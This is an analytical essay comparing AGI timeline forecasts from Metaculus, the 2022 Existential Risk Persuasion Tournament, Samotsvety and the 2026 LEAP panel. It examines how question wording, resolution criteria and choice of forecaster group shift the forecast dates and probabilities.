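A sufficiently capable system could exist for years before either question resolved. The Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot competition, held its last contest in 2019 and never awarded its silver medal, which was for passing a text-only test. The criterion requires only a test "of the type" that would win the medal, so another organiser could run one, but someone would have to judge whether it was similar enough.

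*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest criterion in Metaculus's weakly general AI question because it is the only one with an adversary. Metaculus administrators have also said they interpret it as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. But in February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, claimed that GPT-4.5 had passed an equivalent test and that only the Atari game remained, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), an aggregator's summary of his post. Mollick credited GPT-3 with the Winograd score and GPT-4 with the SAT score, but the question requires a single system to meet all the criteria. A newer model could presumably do everything the older ones did, though someone would still have to check.

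A model can also fail a Turing test because AI companies generally train their assistants to admit to being AI and to refuse dangerous requests. A judge who asks for instructions to make a chemical weapon will probably get a confused reply from a person and a standard refusal from a chatbot. Passing may therefore require a version that its developer has set up to impersonate a human, and few companies have a commercial reason to build and publicise one.

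The SAT criterion allows no more than ten SAT exams in a model's training data, but companies rarely disclose what that data contains. Old exams are widely available online, and companies are unlikely to filter them out for a forecasting question. A model that answers every question correctly could therefore fail because it trained on too many exams, or nobody outside the company could tell whether it had passed. Some later quotations of the criteria omit the limit, so Metaculus may have dropped it.

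A simpler problem with the *Montezuma's Revenge* and model car requirements is that someone has to choose to run the tests. Although the question accepts demonstrations similar to the model Ferrari, no product depends on exploring 24 rooms of a 1980s video game. Benchmarks also fall out of use. When *Forecasting AGI* compared the best models, most had no published score on MMLU or APPS. If more than a tenth of the APPS problems had faulty tests, a perfect programmer could score below 90 percent.

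The weakly general question has a way around most of this. Under its original text, a "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system can meet the criteria is enough, and the question's author and two AI experts vote if anyone disputes it. A company could therefore resolve the question without running the tests in public, but it might be reluctant to do so because announcing that a model can pass for human is awkward publicity.

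Obstacles like these might explain why the weakly general median keeps moving later. Suppose a capable system already exists and each year there is a 29 percent chance that someone completes the remaining tests. The chance that nobody has done so after two years is 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50 percent, so the median is two years away. If nobody does it this year, the median next year will again be two years away, however much AI improves in the meantime. The actual median behaved roughly this way between July 2025 and July 2026. But forecasters could also have become more pessimistic about the abilities themselves, and their range of dates is wider than a constant 29 percent would produce.

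### Passing the tests without being able to do a job

The opposite complaint is that the criteria are too easy. Apart from the Turing test, they are a short list of fixed tasks known in advance. A company could train one model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*, and that model would count as unified because the same network did all three, even if it could not learn a fourth task.

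The tasks are also short. Most paid work involves pursuing a goal over weeks, noticing when the plan has gone wrong and dealing with other people, and none of the criteria test these abilities. *Forecasting AGI* points out that a system could meet every criterion of the general question and still be unable to replace remote workers. The same is true of research, which seldom comes as a list of problems with known answers.

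The long Turing test is the best reply to this objection. The judges can ask about anything, so a system that had only memorised its exams should be easy to catch. In two hours, they can teach the system an unfamiliar game and see how well it plays, but they can't find out whether it could run a project until the end of the year.

Only seven traders took part in the Manifold market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak*, and they put the chance that the general question is too weak at 76 percent. They were forecasting one person's opinion, which is whether the market's creator will feel comfortable describing the system that resolves the general question as AGI.

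The general question could therefore resolve after AGI in the sense of automated office work, if AI can do all intellectual work before it can control a robot. It could also resolve earlier, if a system can build the car and pass the exams but still loses track of a week-long assignment.

### Whether forecasters answer the criteria or the title

Critics suspect that many forecasters don't read the criteria. The question about "general AI" appears in lists next to a date, and someone with a view on AGI can enter it in seconds. The main argument for this suspicion is that the medians look too early for people who have taken the technicalities seriously. If no one intends to build a chatbot that lies about being human, or to keep SAT exams out of its training data, the date for weakly general AI should be later than the date when AI has the underlying abilities.

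The best argument that forecasters follow the written criteria is that Metaculus scores them on those criteria, so ignoring them loses them points. This incentive is weaker than usual for questions that may stay open for decades, because careless forecasters don't get the quick feedback they would get on a question about next month's election.

The forecasts give mixed evidence on whether people answered the questions' titles or their detailed criteria. On 30 October 2025, 332 Metaculus forecasters gave a median of 32.8 months between the creation of a "(weak) AGI" and the first superintelligent AI. Added to the weakly general median of October 2027, that gives July 2030, almost three years before the median for the first "general" system. Adding medians from different groups is only a rough guide, but people who had the ordinary meanings of the titles in mind would be unlikely to expect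 superintelligence before general intelligence. The order makes more sense if those who answered the general question were thinking about robots and tests that nobody has run. However, one might expect a superintelligence to assemble the required model kit fairly quickly, which weakens this explanation.

A smaller forecast suggests the opposite. Forty-one people gave a median of 1.3 years between an AI passing the silver Turing test and the development of "an AGI system". A weakly general system has to pass a test of that kind. Under the written criteria, this interval should therefore be at least as long as the one between the weakly general and general systems, which was then forecast to be over five years. The 41 forecasters probably had a looser idea of AGI in mind.

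Forecasters can also confuse the criteria of two related questions. Manifold's market on "weak AGI" links to the Metaculus question but resolves according to whether industry experts agree that weak AGI has arrived. One trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. Both are requirements of the Metaculus question, but they may be poor reasons to bet against the Manifold market, since the experts could agree that weak AGI has arrived before any system has played the game.

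If forecasters answer the written criteria, October 2032 is their median for a system that passes a particular set of tests, including a robotic one. It is then wrong to call it their date for AGI, and a forecast for AI that can do all office work could reasonably be earlier or later. If they answer the title, October 2032 is a forecast for AGI, but nobody knows under which definition, and the robotics requirement did not affect it. The estimate of up to four years for robotics assumes that forecasters answer the written criteria.

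The crowd probably contains both kinds of forecaster in unknown proportions. If so, its median isn't a date for any single definition, which the formula for splitting a gap needs. The median also can't replace the superforecasters' or the insiders' date in that formula, because it comes from neither group. Superforecasters answered a question with similar criteria in a 2022 tournament, and their answers are better evidence of how they respond to a list of tests.

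## Four wordings in the 2022 forecasting tournament

Within a few months in 2022 and early 2023, superforecasters and AI experts answered four questions about powerful AI, each using a different definition. Two were in a forecasting tournament and two were in a survey that followed it. Because both groups answered all four, the results show how much the wording changes each group's forecasts and how much the groups differ when the wording is the same.

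The answers are no longer current. The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023.

### The tournament and the survey

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) to forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other causes. It recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), a post written jointly with the institute, reports their timeline forecasts.

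The institute could not pay forecasters for accuracy on questions that resolve in 2100, so for long-run questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. This gives them a reason to take the questions seriously, but someone who knows the consensus can score well without knowing anything about the future. The institute also offered prizes for good written arguments. Over four months and four stages, participants revised their forecasts and worked in teams to write up the reasons for and against them.

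Months of discussion brought the superforecasters' dates for "advanced AI" closer together. The standard deviation of their dates fell by 38 percent during the tournament, while that of the AI experts' dates rose by 35 percent. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the main report on the tournament, describes "minimal convergence of beliefs" between the two groups.

Only 32 of the 80 experts specialised in AI, and the others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks or on long-run threats in general. About 42 percent of the experts, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in the dangers of AI. Some of the AI specialists came from industrial labs, but their answers can't substitute for those of lab insiders.

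The follow-up survey did not reward accuracy or involve teamwork, but more people answered it (78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts).

### Four definitions and the answers to them

The tournament's "advanced AI" question asked when a single AI system would meet four criteria. The system had to reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems from the APPS benchmark, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Someone also had to test the system and make it publicly known.

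Another tournament question asked whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm by a given year that AGI exists. It works like a panel-resolved question, but with only one judge. Bostrom was born in 1973, and the superforecasters placed more than half of their probability between 2050 and 2100, when he would be 77 to 127 years old. Many of them were presumably forecasting when AGI would arrive, without giving much thought to whether Bostrom would be alive to affirm it.

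The survey defined AGI as a scenario in which "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or in which AI causes an equally profound transformation, economic or otherwise. The first half resembles the AI Impacts definition of full automation of labour, because AI only has to be able to replace workers, while the second half is a deployment definition.

Finally, the survey defined transformative AI by economic growth. It has arrived if world output in one year is more than 15 percent above the highest output in any earlier year.

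| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median year for "advanced AI" | 2060 (32–34 people) | 2046 (9 people) |
| Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% (27–32 people) | 46% (5 people) |
| Chance of AGI by 2070 | 13% (78 people) | 20% (23 people) |
| Chance of transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% (78 people) | 15% (23 people) |

These rows mix dates with probabilities for two different years, but they can all be compared at 2070. For "advanced AI", the superforecasters' median answers were a 50 percent chance by 2060 and 95 percent by 2120, and the AI experts' were 50 percent by 2046 and 95 percent by 2100. For Bostrom's verdict, the superforecasters' probability rose from 20.5 percent by 2050 to 74.8 percent by 2100, and the AI experts' rose from 46 to 87 percent. Straight lines between these points give the approximate figures below.

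| Chance by 2070 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| "Advanced AI" | about 58% | about 70% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI | about 42% | about 62% |
| AGI, as cheap substitution or equal transformation | 13% | 20% |
| Transformative AI, as 15 percent growth | 3.8% | 15% |

The superforecasters' probability falls by 54 percentage points from the top of the table to the bottom, and the AI experts' falls by 55. Under each wording, the superforecasters gave a lower probability than the AI experts, by 7 to 20 points. The definition would therefore have been a better predictor of a participant's answer than the participant's group.

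The largest drop for both groups comes between the tournament questions and the survey questions. The change of setting probably doesn't explain a fall from about 42 percent to 13, because it made little difference on the one question the institute asked in both. The superforecasters' median probability that growth would pass the 15 percent threshold by 2100 was 2.75 percent in the tournament and 3 percent in the survey. The setting was a possible cause because people might answer more cautiously when they have no teammates and no money at stake, and because many of the 78 superforecasters in the survey had not answered the tournament's AGI questions. The release of ChatGPT doesn't explain the drop either, since it should have raised the later answers.

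The AI experts' answers to the same growth question fell from 25 percent in the tournament to 5 percent in the survey. For this group, the effect of wording is hard to separate from the effect of who answered.

#### Splitting the tournament gap

The two tournament questions provide all four dates required by the earlier formula for splitting a gap, with AI experts in place of insiders. By linear interpolation, the median date for Bostrom's verdict is about 2077 for superforecasters and about 2055 for AI experts.

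| Median year | "Advanced AI" | Bostrom affirms AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | about 2077 |
| AI experts | 2046 | about 2055 |

The superforecasters' date for Bostrom's verdict is 31 years later than the AI experts' date for "advanced AI". Of those 31 years, 14 come from disagreement about when "advanced AI" will arrive. The other 17 are the time the superforecasters expected between "advanced AI" and Bostrom's verdict. The experts expected 9 years between the two milestones, so 9 of the 17 come from the difference in wording and 8 from disagreement about how much longer it will take to satisfy Bostrom.

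Disagreement about the world therefore accounts for 22 years of the 31-year gap, even though the comparison mixes two definitions. One of the dates comes from only five experts, so the exact split is unreliable.

### Growth as a definition

Writing Y(t) for world output in year t, after inflation, the growth definition requires

Y(t) > 1.15 × the highest Y in any earlier year

The definition compares each year with the highest earlier year, not just the previous one, so an economy can't meet it just by recovering from a war or a pandemic. Growth of 15 percent a year would double world output about every five years, compared with more than twenty years at the roughly 3 percent growth that has been normal in recent decades.

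This definition is attractive because statistics offices can determine whether it has been met, without anyone having to judge whether a system is intelligent. Like other deployment definitions, it can go unmet for reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities. For example, there might be too few power stations to run the AI, or people might use the gains to work less. A forecaster could expect AI to be capable of every job by 2040 and still put the chance of 15 percent growth close to zero.

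The survey answers suggest that the superforecasters thought this way. If such growth requires AGI, the chance that it happens by 2070, given AGI by then, is the probability of the growth divided by the probability of AGI. This is 3.8 / 13, or about 29 percent, for the superforecasters and 15 / 20, or 75 percent, for the AI experts. The calculation is crude because it combines medians, but it suggests that the two groups disagree about how the economy would respond to AGI, which is a separate question from when AGI will be built.

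"Transformative AI" also has an older and looser meaning. Ajeya Cotra used it for software with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Her biological anchors model estimates when someone will be able to afford the computation needed to train such a system. Hadshar fed some of the superforecasters' own tournament forecasts into the model and obtained a 35 percent chance by 2070, compared with the 3.8 percent they gave directly for 15 percent growth. Part of that difference comes from the definitions. The rest may reflect assumptions of Cotra's that Hadshar left unchanged, particularly about how much computation is enough, and that the superforecasters may well have rejected.

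#### A probability that falls with time

The superforecasters gave a 3.8 percent chance of passing the growth threshold by 2070 and a 3 percent chance of passing it by 2100. The AI experts gave 15 percent and 5 percent. Both pairs of forecasts are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 should be at least as high.

The use of medians does not explain why the group's answer for 2100 is lower than its answer for 2070. If every person's answer for 2100 were at least as high as their answer for 2070, the group's median for 2100 would be at least as high too. If the same people answered both questions, as the matching numbers of respondents suggest, some of them must have contradicted themselves.

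A likely reason is that the question that produced the earlier year used the label "transformative AI", while the other mentioned only GDP. Without the label, respondents probably thought less about AI and more about the history of economic growth, which has never come close to 15 percent. If so, some respondents reacted more to the question's title than to its criteria, as critics suspect Metaculus forecasters do.

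For the superforecasters, the contradiction amounts to less than one percentage point, which hardly matters beside a 54-point effect of wording. It is more serious for the AI experts. On the 2070 question, they gave four times the superforecasters' probability that growth would pass the threshold, but on the 2100 question in the same survey, the two groups gave 5 and 3 percent. Most of the gap between the groups under the growth definition disappears when the question omits the label. The 75 percent figure above relies on the labelled version, so it is equally doubtful.

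### The ordering test

Hadshar judges "advanced AI", as the tournament defined it, to be harder to achieve than weakly general AI as defined on Metaculus, and easier than general AI as defined there. On the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus medians for those two questions were 2028 and 2040. If superforecasters had shared the Metaculus community's views, their date for advanced AI should have fallen between those years, but it was 2060.

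The two groups never answered the same question, but the ranking still allows a comparison under the same wording. Metaculus forecasters gave 2040 for general AI, so they should have given a date no later than that for the tournament's question, where the superforecasters gave 2060. The superforecasters should in turn have given 2060 or later for the Metaculus question. The gap is at least 20 years under either wording, so matching the wording can't shrink it and would probably widen it.

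One team of superforecasters pointed out in its written rationale that the tournament's question was easier than the Metaculus one, whose median it gave as 2043. But its members thought Metaculus forecasters were underestimating how hard it would be for a single AI to generalise across several tasks. The team said its members mainly disagreed about whether to project from the models of the previous year or two or to take a longer view, in which people had been making overoptimistic predictions about AI for 75 years.

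One weak point in the test is that the ranking isn't strict, because the tournament's question includes *Montezuma's Revenge* and the Metaculus question on general AI does not. A system could assemble the model car and pass the exams without ever being tried on the game, and two teams worried that researchers might never bother to try it. But the weakly general question includes the same game and had a median of 2028, so the Metaculus community didn't expect the game to cause a long delay. For the game to explain the gap, the superforecasters would have to have added two decades to their forecast because of it.

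The two groups may also have read their questions differently. The tournament's participants spent months discussing the criteria and writing about them. If many people on Metaculus had a looser idea of AGI in mind, the definitions people used may not have differed in strictness in the same way as the written ones. Some of the 20-year gap would then be a wording effect after all.

The test is also weaker evidence about superforecasters in particular than it seems, because the AI experts' median of 2046 falls outside the Metaculus range too, by six years. With nine respondents, that isn't strong evidence, but it suggests that some of the gap between the superforecasters and Metaculus comes from the Metaculus crowd being unusually optimistic.

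#### Did the tournament use the Metaculus definition?

The tournament's question has four parts. Three closely match the Metaculus question on general AI, but the fourth involves an Atari game instead of the robot that Metaculus requires. A widely read summary, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, mistakenly states that the superforecasters used "the same definition as Metaculus", which its table describes as having four parts and including robotic manipulation.

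Correcting the mistake makes the superforecasters look more sceptical, because they gave a later date than Metaculus for a milestone that didn't require any progress in robotics. The earlier estimate that the robot requirement accounts for up to about four years of the Metaculus date comes from 2025 forecasts, so it can't simply be added to the 20 years, but it would make the difference larger.

80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, attributes the same definition to the forecasting team Samotsvety. This is also wrong, and a larger error, because Samotsvety's definition has only one test.

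### Samotsvety's two forecasts

Samotsvety is a team of forecasters with strong records, mostly on geopolitical and technological questions that resolve within a year. Some of its members are superforecasters. The group had paid more attention to AI than the tournament's superforecasters had. Most members had at least read a long report by Joe Carlsmith on AI risk, and they had discussed it section by section over several weeks.

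In January 2023, eight Samotsvety members forecast when a system would be able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5 percent for general knowledge who can consult experts. Their average probabilities were 31 percent by 2030, 63 percent by 2050 and 81 percent by 2100 (Samotsvety, 2023). Their individual median years ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041. The median of those years, which is the measure the tournament used, was 2038, 22 years earlier than the superforecasters' date for "advanced AI".

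The two definitions are fairly similar, since a long adversarial Turing test is probably the hardest part of the tournament's question. The opponent in Samotsvety's test is tougher, but the group told its members to interpret the definition "in spirit" to avoid awkward edge cases. The superforecasters had to allow for the chance that nobody would test a capable system on an old video game. Unlike the superforecasters, Samotsvety's members had also had two months with ChatGPT. Each of these differences could explain some of the 22-year gap.

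An earlier forecast by the same group is better evidence because its definition is nearly identical to the one in the tournament's follow-up survey. In September 2022, at the request of the FTX Foundation, a charitable funder, eleven members forecast when AI would transform the world as profoundly as if cheap AI could fully substitute for human labour. Samotsvety (2022) gives 32 percent within 20 years and 73 percent by 2100. Linear interpolation gives about 52 percent by 2070, compared with 13 percent from the superforecasters in the survey.

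| | Samotsvety, September 2022 | Superforecasters, survey |
|---|---|---|
| People | 11 | 78 |
| Within 20 years (late 2042) | 32% | not asked |
| By 2070 | about 52% | 13% |
| By 2100 | 73% | not asked |

The gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters is the largest in this material between two groups of skilled forecasters answering the same wording, and it is much wider than the gap between superforecasters and the tournament's AI experts. The lowest answer from any Samotsvety member was 10 percent within 20 years, so even that person was probably less sceptical than the typical superforecaster. A Turing test or robot requirement can't explain the difference, and neither can ChatGPT, which was released after Samotsvety's forecast.

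The difference may reflect who joined more than what they learned. Samotsvety recruited some members through social connections and acknowledges that this tilted it towards effective altruism. Its separate forecast from the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement beforehand was 26 percent within 20 years, still far above the superforecasters' figure. People who find AI important could still have been more likely to take part. Epoch AI rated Samotsvety's timelines the best judgment-based forecast in its literature review, although Samotsvety calls Epoch's staff "our colleagues" and had updated its forecast at their request.

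Samotsvety's estimate of the chance of AGI by about 2042 rose from 32 percent in September to roughly 50 percent in January. The group attributed the rise to more time spent on the question and more experience with the latest systems. But its definition of AGI had also changed, from an economic transformation to a Turing test, and the tournament's superforecasters treated those two types of milestone very differently. Some of the rise therefore probably came from the new definition.

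#### Another panel of superforecasters

Superforecasters' estimates have differed between groups. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, asked a separate panel of superforecasters to review the report on AI risk that Samotsvety's members had read. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that the panel's median in May 2023 was a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2070, about three times the survey's 13 percent.

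The same panel, a second group of superforecasters asked after the release of ChatGPT, gave an 80 percent chance that building "APS systems" will be possible and affordable by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research or hacking, and can plan and understand what gaining power would achieve. This group's answer therefore also halved, from 80 to 40 percent, when the wording changed. Carlsmith points out that the two answers are compatible because the thresholds differ, but doubts whether the definitions justify so large a gap.

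### Inconsistent answers and small samples

The follow-up survey also asked, more crudely, how far people agreed that AGI would arise within the next 50 years, meaning by the end of 2072. About 38 percent of the superforecasters agreed, but only 26 percent had given AGI at least a 50 percent chance of arising by 2070. Among the experts as a whole, 61 percent agreed and 36 percent had given it at least a 50 percent chance. The two or three extra years can't explain these gaps. Anyone who agrees that something will happen should think it more likely than not, so at least one superforecaster in ten and one expert in four seem to have given inconsistent answers.

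This supports the idea that wording matters, since a plain statement about AGI drew more optimistic answers than a numerical question with a definition attached. But it may also mean that many of the superforecasters had one vague view of AI, which they expressed differently in answering each question, rather than four precise views about four milestones. If so, the 17 years between their dates for "advanced AI" and for Bostrom's verdict are a poor estimate of how long they expected the world to take to get from one to the other.

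The experts' samples are a problem mainly for the comparison between groups. With five respondents, the median is one person's answer. If five people are drawn at random from a population, there is a 1 in 16 chance (2 × 0.5⁵) that all their answers fall on the same side of the population's median, so that even the full range of answers misses it. These five were not drawn at random, since they had chosen to enter the tournament, stay in it and answer that question.

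The direction of the difference is better supported, because the experts as a whole were also less sceptical than the superforecasters on all four questions. Their medians were 2046 for "advanced AI" (23 to 24 respondents), 45.5 percent for Bostrom's verdict by 2050 (12 to 15), 25 percent for AGI by 2070 (59) and 16 percent for transformative AI by 2070 (58). The same people answered several questions, so the four results aren't independent.

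The wider group's answers raise doubts about why the experts were less sceptical than the superforecasters. The experts as a whole gave AGI by 2070 a 25 percent chance, and the AI specialists among them gave it 20 percent, so those who worked on pandemics, nuclear weapons and other risks must have been at least as optimistic about AI progress as the specialists. Technical knowledge can't explain that. A more plausible explanation is that people who devote their careers to catastrophic risks, or who volunteer for a tournament about them, find dramatic change easier to believe in. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 short-run questions that resolved by mid-2025.

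## One AGI definition put to experts and superforecasters

In the 2022 tournament, only nine AI experts gave a date for "advanced AI" and five forecast Bostrom's verdict. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger comparison in April and May 2026, giving one AGI definition to both the experts and the superforecasters on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The superforecasters' median date was three years earlier than the experts'.

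### The panel

The institute launched LEAP in June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they looked for the experts policymakers would be most inclined to consult, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists and technical staff at AI companies. The tournament's experts had volunteered for months of debate about threats to humanity, so LEAP's experts are probably less excitable.

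Most of the 60 superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2 percent for accuracy in at least one year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament organised by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The others qualified by doing very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site.

In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. About a quarter of their written explanations ran to more than 100 words, compared with 47 percent of the superforecasters'. This suggests that the superforecasters put in at least as much effort as the experts, though long explanations don't prove careful reading.

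At launch, only 20 of LEAP's 339 experts worked at one of five leading AI companies. Even if all 20 gave earlier dates than everyone else, removing them would move the median only from the 170th answer in the original order to the 180th, or from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. The experts' median is therefore close to the median of the experts outside those companies.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported the AGI results for all the experts together, though a separate median for the lab employees would be more useful. Expert groups differed little in LEAP's first three waves, but those waves did not include the AGI question, so their results can't substitute for a separate median.

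### The AGI question and the answers

Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expect this to happen, assuming that it does. As the Forecasting Research Institute defined it, AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every primarily non-physical occupation, across all sectors, it can outperform the 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is how well professionals performed in 2025.
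- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Because the definition covers "every" occupation, a system must meet the threshold even in the hardest one. A system that outperformed professionals at every task in all other occupations, but at only 85 percent of a judge's tasks, would not qualify. The 10 percent allowance within each occupation makes the test easier, perhaps by a lot. In Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee's conference survey, raising the threshold from 90 to 99 percent of tasks doubled the median forecast. The 2025 standard also keeps the threshold from rising as professionals use AI to improve their work.

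Unlike the AI Impacts questions, the definition as stated in the institute's post doesn't exempt work in which being human is itself an advantage. A panelist who read the definition literally might therefore not expect AGI until machines can outperform priests and therapists.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that most of the panel agrees AGI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
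| Year with a 25% chance, if before 2100 | 2039 | not given |
| Year with a 50% chance, if before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |
| Year with a 75% chance, if before 2100 | 2065 | not given |

The post's footnote raises the standard to "top human performance" but is more lenient about breadth. It requires success only on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, pooled across the economy, so a system could do badly in a few occupations and still pass. It also omits the cost limit and the panel's vote.

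Panelists probably read the main text's version, since it has the exact thresholds and the footnote looks like a loose summary. If they saw the footnote's version instead, 2047 and 2050 are dates for a different milestone. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment objected that the institute's post about an earlier LEAP wave left out qualifications that were in the full report.

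LEAP's experts also gave a later date than the published researchers in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, who put HLMI at 2042. HLMI should be harder to reach in most respects, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. But LEAP's definition sets a higher standard of performance and requires a vote. It is also phrased in terms of occupations, and researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave far later dates when asked about occupations. LEAP's experts include many economists and policy specialists, and the two surveys combined individual answers differently, so it isn't possible to tell which of these factors explains LEAP's later date.

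### Removing the condition

The experts' median date for AGI was 2050 if it arrives before 2100, which they thought 80 percent likely. Multiplying their conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives an overall chance of AGI of 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures gives the overall median of about 2057 calculated earlier.

The superforecasters' answers imply a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2047. If their dates were spread like the experts', their unconditional median would be about 2054. Because both groups gave the same probability of arrival, removing the condition makes both medians later by about the same amount and hardly changes the gap between them.

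This method treats the medians of separate answers as if they described one person's beliefs. Three invented panelists show how that can go wrong.

| Invented panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | about 29% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 90% | 36% |

The medians of the first two columns are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent, but the median of the panelists' overall chances is 36 percent. They differ because panelist C doubts that AGI will arrive at all but expects it soon if it does. If the panelists ranked in the same order in both columns, multiplying the medians would give exactly the right answer. Real panelists are probably closer to that pattern, since someone who expects AGI within fifteen years is unlikely to doubt that it will arrive this century. This problem is therefore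 unlikely to throw the 2057 estimate off by much, although the straight line between 2050 and 2065 adds its own error.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

In 2022, the superforecasters' date for "advanced AI" was 14 years later than the AI experts'. But the LEAP result is good evidence that superforecasters don't always give later dates than experts when both groups answer the same question.

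The three-year difference in the other direction is too small to show much. There are only 60 superforecasters, and people's AGI dates vary widely. If the middle half of the superforecasters' dates covered 25 years, for example, the standard error of their median would be about three years, before counting any uncertainty in the experts' median. The two groups may well have had the same views, or the superforecasters may have been slightly more sceptical.

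It is harder to say why the gap closed, because the date of the survey, the people and the definition had all changed.

| | 2022 tournament | LEAP, April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | One system passes four tests | One system outperforms professionals in every non-physical occupation |
| Experts | 2046 (9 AI specialists) | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 2047, if before 2100 |

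The superforecasters' date moved 13 years earlier, or six years using their estimated unconditional median of 2054, even though the milestone probably became harder. The experts' date moved slightly later despite nearly four years of rapid progress in AI. AI experts in general are unlikely to have become more sceptical over that period, so the likely reasons are the harder definition and the different selection of experts. Some of the gap may therefore have closed because the institute compared superforecasters with a more cautious group of experts.

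The answer format may also have contributed to the change in the superforecasters' forecasts. In the survey that followed the tournament, they gave AGI a 13 percent chance by 2070, a date set by the institute. LEAP's panelists first answered a question about 2100, then gave years for fixed probabilities. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers given fixed probabilities put HLMI 17 years earlier than those given fixed years. The format probably can't explain the whole change from 13 percent by 2070 to 40 percent by 2047.

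LEAP has better evidence that superforecasters changed their minds, because the same people answered one of its questions twice. In mid-2025 and again in April–May 2026, panelists estimated how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on the Technological Richter Scale, forecaster Nate Silver's scale for comparing technologies. It puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (a "technology of the century") and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times.

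| Average expected level in 2040 | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Difference | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The difference between the groups halved in nine months, although the wording and the people stayed the same. The superforecasters' most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. The scale measures AI's effect on society, so these answers don't give a date for AGI. The averages also hide changes in both directions. Of all participants, 15 percent raised their forecast by more than one level and 11 percent lowered it by more than one level.

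The change fits with the rest of LEAP. In its first three waves, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts, but in 2026 they gave earlier dates than the experts for both a software benchmark and AGI. Superforecasters may have changed their forecasts more because their earlier ones were further off. Todd (2026), a LEAP panelist, argues in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters had underestimated progress by more than AI experts had. The institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that experts had also underestimated progress on benchmarks.

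Asking the same people the AGI question again would show whether the superforecasters' dates are still moving earlier. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describe LEAP's next two waves, which focused on other subjects.

### The 2025 question about slow and rapid progress

LEAP's first wave included another broad question about AI progress, which shows how a question resolved by a panel's judgment can go wrong. The institute described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the "rapid" one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The "moderate" scenario falls between these two. Panelists estimated what percentage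 of LEAP panelists will, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for actual progress.

The experts' average answers were 23 percent for "rapid" and 28 percent for "slow", which leaves 49 percent for "moderate". Murphy and colleagues at first reported the 23 percent as a probability.

#### Three readings of one question

titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguished three questions that a panelist could have been answering:

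- What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
- What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The institute had asked the third, described the second in a footnote and reported the answers as if it had asked the first.

In titotal's example, a panelist thinks there is a 23 percent chance that progress will be rapid. The same panelist thinks that the panel will choose "rapid" with 90 percent probability if progress really is rapid and with 20 percent probability if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

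0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

so the right answer to the second question is 36 percent, although the panelist's own belief is 23.

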